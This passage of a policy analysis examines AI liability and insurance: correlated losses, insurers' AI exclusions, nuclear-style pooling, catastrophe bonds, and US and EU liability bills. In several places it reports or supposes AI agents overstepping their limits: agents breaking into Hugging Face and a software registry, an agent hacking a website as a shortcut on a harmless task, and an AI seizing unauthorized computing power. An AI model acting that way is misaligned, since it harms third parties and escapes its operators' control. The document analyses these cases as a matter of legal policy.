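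Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model and lose money only if it fails, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average annual payout is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it always needs $10 billion on hand. If investors want 5% a year for leaving their money at risk, the insurer has to charge about $57,000 per policy, compared with a little over $10,100 when the losses are independent. Many customers would refuse to pay $57,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000.

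Selling more policies doesn't help. With 20,000 policies, the reserve for independent losses would grow by about 40% while premiums doubled, but the insurer would need $20 billion for the model failure. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, normally spread risk across many companies and countries, but this works less well if customers everywhere rely on the same few models.

The real market lies between these extremes. Companies use different models, and a company that has an employee check each answer may catch an error that costs another company $1 million. Still, if one failure hit only a tenth of the policies, the insurer would owe $1 billion at once, ten times its average annual payout.

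### What insurers are excluding

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover the losses it causes. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from liability policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed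 excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover for a lawsuit if the plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used.

These figures count permissions to exclude AI, not actual exclusions. AIG says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has no current plans to use the exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer does so. But Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents, whose mistakes may be harder to cover under existing policies.

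CSIS makes the gap in insurance cover look wider than it is. It cites a Geneva Association table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But companies buy different policies for different risks. If exactly one type of policy covered each risk, 98 combinations would still be excluded. The more useful finding is that some AI risks aren't covered by any type of policy.

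For ordinary accidents, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey may be right that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. If a robot injures a worker or a customer, general liability or product liability insurance will often pay. Cyber policies can cover a privacy breach involving AI, and employment policies can cover claims over a biased hiring tool.

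### What AI-only policies pay

A small market for AI-only policies has appeared alongside the exclusions. CSIS and Hindustan Times report these limits:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | False outputs, poor performance and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Munich Re | Errors by a model, such as accuracy below an agreed level | $50 million |
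| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents that pass an audit against a safety standard | $50 million |

Coverage also depends on a policy's definitions. Bloomberg Law found that some policies cover only models the customer has declared, and only for their declared purposes. Others exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most uses of a frontier model.

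These limits may be enough for a company that uses AI to answer customers' questions, but they are tiny for a frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has agreed to a copyright settlement five times that size, which its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, though Anthropic's filing supports his claim.

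OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive makes the developer set money aside before an accident. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, all of that money comes from the developer, so victims gain little from the arrangement if the loss is larger than the developer's assets.

Systemic losses and catastrophes need different remedies. If a faulty update made 5,000 companies' agents pay false invoices, each claim might be small enough to insure, but they would all arrive together. An insurer can limit this risk by selling fewer policies to users of any one model. That wouldn't protect it from a single attack that shuts down a power grid for weeks, because one customer's claim could exceed everything the insurer has. Someone has to provide far more money or agree in advance that part of the damage will go unpaid.

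### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when private companies began building nuclear power plants. Insurers would not cover a major accident at a price the owners could afford. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, provides coverage in layers.

Each nuclear operator must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion. Operators pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens. After a $10 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would owe about $100 million per reactor, in yearly installments.

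*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act also caps liability at the most insurance available to the industry. If an accident caused $20 billion in damage, about $4.5 billion would exceed the cap, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay it. Finally, under the act, the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims therefore know where to claim, and insurers don't have to reserve money for the same accident under several companies' policies.

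In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers would define them by the size of the damage, the type of technical failure, or what the AI system attacked. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory.

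Making only developers liable for the largest losses conflicts with the evidence from aircraft and malpractice, which favors keeping some liability on users and deployers. Trout answers that deployers can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous. His rule would also leave deployers liable for ordinary accidents, where their care probably matters most. But if a power company connects an agent to its control room against the developer's advice and this causes a blackout, the company should surely pay part of the cost.

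Reactors are also much easier to insure than AI models. CSIS points out that there are about a hundred of them, in known places, under one federal agency. Companies have built frontier models into millions of business processes, and it may be hard to say when a failure has become a catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The drug company Merck had a similar dispute with its insurers, worth about $1.4 billion, over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which Merck's policies excluded. They settled only in January 2024, so victims of an AI catastrophe could wait years for payment unless the law clearly defined the triggering event.

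The second layer would also work differently with so few developers. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $30 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $6 billion after a rival's accident. This would closely resemble shared residual liability with a limit on each rival's share. But the accident might drive customers and investors away from all five developers when their payments were due.

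### Is a cap on liability a subsidy?

Critics can object that a liability cap subsidizes a dangerous industry, because others bear any damage above it. Trout replies that every company's liability is already capped by what it can pay. If lawmakers set the cap well above that amount and require insurance up to it, victims recover more than they would from an uninsured company with unlimited liability.

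His reply works if the cap is high enough. The table returns to the developer with $100 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss:

| Rule | Paid after the catastrophe | Unpaid | Expected unpaid loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | $100 billion | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured | $200 billion | $800 billion | $8 billion |
| $30 billion cap, fully insured | $30 billion | $970 billion | $9.7 billion |

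The $200 billion cap reduces the hidden subsidy, while the $30 billion cap increases it. A pool in the low tens of billions would therefore be a poor cap on this developer's liability, but it could still help pay for losses if the developer stayed liable for the rest.

Developers are also much larger than when Trout wrote. Investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would add little safety, but a cap of $200 billion might now protect a developer's shareholders from damages they could otherwise pay. It is hard to say how much it would protect them, because a catastrophe would probably destroy much of the company's value before victims could collect anything.

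Trout also argues for a cap because premiums would be prohibitive without one, and because frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it. The second reason is a fair argument for subsidizing AI, but a cap makes the victims pay for the subsidy unless the government compensates them, for example through a fund like the one for vaccines.

Insurance cover of $200 billion would be more than 600 times what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. No developer could comply if Congress required that much now, so a mandate would have to start much lower or rely on public money.

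### The government as insurer

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, the U.S. government reinsures part of the largest losses from terrorism. The AIUC report warns that this program works in practice as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has made companies less careful.

CSIS therefore prefers layered coverage like the nuclear system's, in which private money pays first. It wants Congress to prepare a federal layer for AI but to wait for better data on losses before setting its terms. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI auditing, sponsored the CSIS study.) CSIS adds that the federal layer would cost nothing if private insurers manage without help, because it would never pay out. But a developer that expects the government to cover the worst losses for free has less reason to prevent them, even in years when nothing goes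 wrong.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the government can't avoid being the insurer of last resort, because it could not credibly refuse to help the victims of a disaster. He would make any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power pay for this protection in advance, through a fee based on the risk. The fee would work even for a catastrophe too large for the developer or the government to pay for afterward.

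A well-priced fee would give the developer with $100 billion at stake a reason to take the $2 billion precaution it declined. If the government charged the developer for its full expected damage, the fee would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The developer would save $5 billion in fees by spending $2 billion.

But the government would have to know that the precaution halves the risk. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, every year using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, they do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to be honest too. A developer would have a reason to understate its own risk, so the government could leave out that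 developer's answer when setting the developer's fee.

The survey would show what experts believe, but they could all be wrong about a kind of accident that has never happened. The fee might also fail to reward careful developers. Trout criticizes old nuclear indemnity fees for failing to reward careful operators, because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. Unless the survey also asked about each developer's precautions, two developers training equally large models would pay the same fee even if one was far more careful.

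Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, adding public money to projects that several developers fund. Under his formula, quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This would give developers a reason to pay for research that helps their competitors. It would also tempt them to collect the public money by agreeing to fund each other's projects, so Trout would need rules against collusion.

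### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. In his 2025 paper, Trout says insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make customers pay the first part of each loss, charge them more if they are riskier, inspect them, or refuse to cover those that ignore its safety rules.

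Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building rules. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry also has a member-owned insurer that requires its members to join a body that does its own inspections. When one utility did not act on that body's warnings, the body shared them with the utility's board and federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job.

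Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one for ordinary business uses of AI. CSIS summarizes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, they may even have helped finance the criminals.

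Trout attributes such differences to competition, which can undermine an insurer's safety work. Rivals can copy research that an insurer pays for, and customers can leave an insurer that demands expensive precautions for a less demanding one. He therefore favors a single specialized insurer for frontier AI, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Under his proposal, lawmakers would require the major developers to buy cover for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Developers could not meet this requirement with a captive insurer that bears the risk alone. He expects much less benefit from a broad requirement covering routine accidents, where unhappy customers already put pressure on companies.

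The proposal fits the evidence from fire, nuclear and cyber insurance reasonably well, though Trout has a possible conflict of interest because he works for AIUC. Its weakness is that the companies that a mutual is supposed to discipline would also own it. Five developers in a race might agree on lenient rules, or use the rules to keep out a sixth. The nuclear body had the backing of a federal regulator, and utilities were not racing each other to build more powerful reactors.

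Insurers also need to be able to assess the models they cover. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers limit access to their most capable models and public benchmarks no longer distinguish between strong models. A mutual could require access as a condition of membership, but an outside insurer selling $50 million of cover probably could not insist on it.

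The amount of cover an insurer provides limits its financial interest in safety, just as a developer's assets limit its own interest. With $200 billion of cover for the $1 trillion loss, neither the insurer nor a developer paying a fair premium would gain from buying the $2 billion precaution. This undercuts Trout's claim that raising the cap far above $200 billion would add little care. The cover would have to reach $400 billion to make the precaution worth buying, unless the insurer charged extra for uncertainty or required the precaution as a condition of cover for some other reason. A strictly liable developer's own stake would have to reach the same threshold.

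Like liability, insurance can discourage companies from looking for problems. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer might deny liability cover to a company's executives because of a safety issue reported inside the company. That could make executives take reports more seriously, but it could also make them prefer not to receive any. An insurer that wants to know about problems would do better to promise not to withdraw a customer's cover because of an honest report.

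### Could investors cover the losses instead?

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes the same for AI. (Daniel Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk.) Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them interest every year. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would go toward the damage and the investors would lose it.

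The money would be there before the accident, so victims would not depend on the developer staying solvent. Correlated losses could not bankrupt the scheme either, because investors could lose only what they had put in. But they would want a high return for a risk this uncertain. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and an extra return of four to six times that, so the developer would pay

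2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

They estimate that five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. The resulting $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds, at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. They expect the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators required the bonds. That amount would be valuable after a serious cyberattack but still negligible in a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

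Bonds also don't make correlated losses cheap to insure. If the insurer with 10,000 policies on the same model raised its $10 billion with bonds, and investors wanted the same multiple of a 1% expected loss, it would pay them $500 million to $700 million a year, which is about what it would have had to charge without the bonds.

Reti and Weil would reward safety by linking each developer's interest rate to an independent index of its safety practices. The effect would be small at first. A developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year by cutting its rate from 14% to 10%. It would need $50 billion of bonds for the same cut to pay for a $2 billion precaution. Public audits for the index might do more good than the lower rate, since customers and regulators could also use the results.

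The hardest part is deciding when the bonds pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of a certain amount of computing power, would allow quick payment, but it might trigger payment when there was no harm or fail to trigger it after a catastrophe. Payment could also depend on the whole industry's AI losses, though a careless developer would then bear less of the cost of its own accidents. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it.

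A reader of their article asked whether such a bond would pay if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers acted together. Another thought that the worst catastrophes might leave no courts to decide whether the bond should pay. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could equally mean that investors didn't trust the definition of a catastrophe, or didn't want an investment likely to fail at the same time as their technology shares.

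## Which earlier liability regimes do current AI laws and bills copy?

American lawmakers are borrowing from earlier liability regimes, often with opposite effects. For the same kind of catastrophe, a bill in Illinois would protect a developer from liability if it had published safety reports, while a model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make the developer pay however careful it had been. A borrowed rule may work differently for AI if lawmakers leave out something the original depended on, such as a regulator or a compensation fund.

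### Shields for developers

Illinois SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, contains the broadest liability shield. It covers "critical harms", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

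A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of its test results when it released the model. The protocol must cover topics such as testing and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could therefore write an undemanding protocol, follow it, and keep this protection.

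The threshold can also let a developer owe less when more people are hurt. Suppose a developer's carelessness lets an agent hack a hospital and seriously injure 99 patients, whose losses average $3 million. The developer could owe $297 million. If the attack seriously injures a 100th patient, a developer that met the bill's conditions owes nothing, which gives it a reason to prove the additional injury. The $1 billion threshold for property damage is also lower than the copyright settlement that Anthropic has agreed to pay. The bill would therefore remove liability for some losses that a frontier developer can afford, where the threat of a lawsuit should best deter carelessness.

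The vaccine act is the obvious precedent for SB 3444's liability shield, but the act also created a compensation fund, which SB 3444 does not, and the FDA reviews vaccines before sale. Victims could still sue whoever used the model, but a terrorist or a small deployer may have little money. Developers can also qualify for the shield by giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. This is closer to the FDA's role, but the agency would not have to approve anything.

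OpenAI supports Illinois bill SB3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reports that critics consider the bill unusually permissive. The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

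Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, as with similar laws in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Injured people can't sue under any of the three, so they still depend on ordinary tort law.

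In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a narrower liability shield, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their model to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation, including the model's known limits, and would lose protection for reckless or willful misconduct.

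The RISE Act resembles a rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor usually has no separate duty to warn the patient. But that rule limits only claims about warnings and applies to drugs that a regulator has approved, whereas the bill would cover more kinds of claim without requiring approval.

Lummis's shield leaves the client someone to sue, since the professional stays liable and often has malpractice insurance. Whether that is enough depends on how well professionals can catch a model's mistakes. By De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning, the case for the shield would weaken once models became so accurate that checking them wasn't worth the effort.

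The White House has also asked Congress to shield AI developers from liability when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum's summary of its policy framework. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, on similar reasoning. But a gun does nothing until someone fires it, whereas an AI agent could break into a website because that was the quickest way to finish a harmless task, without any third party misusing it.

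### How California dropped its safe harbor

California's SB 813 originally proposed a safe harbor. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury told clients that the bill might let developers defend themselves in court by citing certification from an independent body. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on September 9, 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which contains no liability shield. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for approving independent auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

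Negligence law already treats industry custom similarly. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios even though most tugboats didn't carry them. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it, because a whole industry can be careless. Under SB 813, a jury could hear that a developer had passed an audit and still decide that the developer should have done more.

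This gives developers less reason to get audited than the original safe harbor would have, but it also avoids granting immunity for a superficial audit. Superficial audits are a risk because the developer may choose and pay the auditor. The law bars payments that depend on the result, but an auditor might still be lenient with a client it wants to keep.

### Bills that treat AI as a product

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, copies an earlier liability regime almost word for word in places. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a guide by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces part of the bill to a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a mostly conservative group that writes model bills for state legislatures. The AI bill replaces traditional law's "manufacturing" with "development or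 process used to produce".

Under the bill, developers would face claims for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A plaintiff claiming defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not expressly define.

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that plaintiffs could rely on circumstantial evidence when a harm ordinarily results from a defect. That would help someone whose AI-guided wheelchair drove into a wall more than it would help the family of a teenager who died by suicide, because suicide has many causes besides a defect.

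Device lawsuits also relied on public injury reports, and a regulator reviewed new devices before sale. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists neither a comparable duty to report injuries nor a review before release. The bill would let more people sue but give them little help in finding out what went wrong.

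The AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers closely resembles state laws that protect retailers. In many states, a shop that sold a defective product can leave the lawsuit if the manufacturer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. Under the Act, a deployer could leave on the same terms unless it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer would face the claim in its place.

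Suppose a clinic uses a model from a developer that has since gone bankrupt, and the model's advice causes a patient $5 million of harm. The patient could sue the clinic as if it had built the model. The clinic could seek reimbursement from the developer, but may recover little. If the clinic has only $1 million, the patient collects no more than that. Deployers would have good reason to buy from large, solvent developers, which might improve safety but would hurt startups and open models.

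The rule also mostly treats deployers like shops, although a shop usually sells a toaster unchanged, while a deployer decides what an agent can access and whether an employee checks its work. A deployer that made those choices carelessly, but didn't modify or intentionally misuse the model, could leave the federal case. It might still be liable under state negligence law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. But the studies of aircraft owners and doctors support keeping direct legal pressure on users.

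The bill addresses two gaps in existing law. Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an American representative to receive legal papers, although the representative would not need to have money to pay a judgment. The bill would also bar contracts from unreasonably limiting liability for harm, which would weaken the caps in developers' terms.

The bill would also cover harm that happened before it passes, as long as the suit is filed afterward. That could compensate more victims, but it can't change how much care anyone took before the bill passed. Mondaq notes that applying the bill retroactively raises questions of fairness and due process. The product approach has also spread beyond Congress to a similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026).

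Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would expose AI developers to negligence and strict liability claims for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment and require chatbot developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

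Traditional product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and courts usually leave purely financial losses to contracts and other areas of law. That limit keeps the number of claims manageable. A physical injury also tends to have a definite time and place, while the damage a false statement does to someone's reputation can be hard to trace. American defamation law normally requires some fault by the speaker, partly to protect free speech. If Blackburn's draft allowed strict liability for a chatbot's false statements, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

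### Rules for agents and catastrophes

The AI Agent Accountability Act borrows from criminal law. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

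The existing hacking law mainly targets people who break in on purpose. It lets some victims sue, but it specifically excludes lawsuits over the negligent design of software. The new bill would move toward a negligence standard by making liability depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a model whose hacking skills also help companies find their own security flaws.

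Criminal penalties partly address the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence to an insurer or a subsidiary. The "reason to know" standard also makes it riskier for a developer to avoid testing. But prosecutors would still need to trace an attack to its source. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced the RubyGems registry to stop accepting new accounts. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating.

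Dickinson Wright, a law firm, still described the bill as a proposal on November 9. The firm warns that a major AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms can shift the cost of a civil claim to the customer, but not the developer's criminal responsibility.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This resembles the older principle that owners can't shift blame to their machines. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, so the rule doesn't create strict liability.

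Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties, who never chose to use the AI, to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents.

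Product liability went through a similar change in the 20th century. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California let people sue the manufacturer of a car that hit theirs after allegedly going out of control because of a defect. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who at least have a chance to inspect a product. That argument suits AI agents well, but a company whose files disappear may not know that an agent took them, whereas the people in the other car knew what had hit them.

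The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting, and hold developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. Courts have traditionally reserved that rule for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. Millions of people use frontier models every day, so a court might not extend the rule to AI on its own, but a legislature could.

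A blasting company can usually insure against the damage its explosives might do. The model bill's findings describe harm too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure, and some of it could exceed a developer's assets too. The nuclear regime handles this with compulsory insurance and a shared industry pool. Without something similar, strict liability would leave much of a trillion-dollar loss unpaid.

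### What changes in Europe

Unlike Congress, the European Union has enacted a law. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 directive for products that enter the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, but the directive's recitals treat an AI system as new if an update or continued learning substantially changes it. A developer that keeps updating an older service could therefore bring it under the new rules.

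The directive counts software as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to learn after release when they judge this. A developer can also be liable for a defective model that another company builds into its own product with the developer's consent.

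The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model at no charge should be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable. This resembles the protection for suppliers of implant materials.

A large company's position is less certain if it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, because courts could consider the release commercial. Some licenses also restrict how people may use a model, and a court might not regard such a model as free and open-source.

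The rules on evidence address several problems in tracing AI harm. A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

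Once a victim has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would be most useful against a developer that holds all the logs. They wouldn't help someone who can't identify which model was involved, since a court can't order disclosure from an unknown defendant. They might also be of little help in cases like the Raines', where the dispute is more about a person's state of mind than the software's complexity.

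The directive covers fewer kinds of harm than Blackburn's draft. People, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes even if the owner also used it privately. Under this directive, Hugging Face could not have recovered its losses from a break-in, and neither could a customer who lost only a place in a fitness class. They might still have claims under other national laws.

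Developers are not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was released or last under their control, except in countries that have chosen to remove this defense. A developer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. But a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal might qualify, and frontier models may well have such abilities.

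The revised directive also no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, which the 1985 version allowed at no less than 70 million euros. Removing the cap exposes more of a developer's assets after a disaster, but the directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance for damages beyond those assets. The EU's separate proposal on AI liability would also have made negligence claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

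### What both sides claim about innovation

Supporters of liability mostly argue from fairness and incentives. In a statement in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, claims that the bill "does not prevent companies from innovating" because it only holds them accountable for their choices. This argument about incentives leaves open how many products the added cost would stop.

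Opponents' claims are no better supported, as they are predictions without measurements behind them. Lummis's office said that outdated liability rules discourage innovation by exposing developers to unlimited legal risk. The White House framework warns of excessive lawsuits, and MeriTalk reports that President Trump has repeatedly argued that new AI restrictions could hinder American technology. Colorado's governor made a similar prediction when he signed a broad AI law in 2024, and the state later replaced the law with a narrower one.

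The AI LEAD Act's sponsors could have cited Viscusi and Moore's finding that moderate liability went with more R&D, and Lummis could have cited the withdrawal of implant suppliers. A16z names the vaccine and aircraft acts as models, although an act's existence doesn't show that it worked. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its 2022 proposal for the revised directive, but that assessment is a forecast, and the first products covered by the new rules won't reach the market until after December 9.

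| Measure | Latest known stage | Closest earlier regime | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to committee, May 2026 | Vaccine act | Compensation fund and safety approval |
| Lummis's RISE Act | Introduced, June 2025 | Drug makers' duty to warn doctors | Approval of the product |
| California SB 813 | Signed, September 2026 | Industry custom in negligence law | Any duty to get an audit |
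| AI LEAD Act | Introduced, September 2025 | Product liability, with retailer protection | Injury reports and review before sale |
| Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Product liability | Focus on physical, traceable harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced, October 2026 | Federal hacking law | A human who intends the break-in |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Bystanders' product claims | An easily identified product |
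| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published, July 2026 | Strict liability for blasting | Losses small enough to pay or insure |
| Revised EU directive | Covers products released after December 9, 2026 | 1985 product liability directive | Physical products with stable designs |
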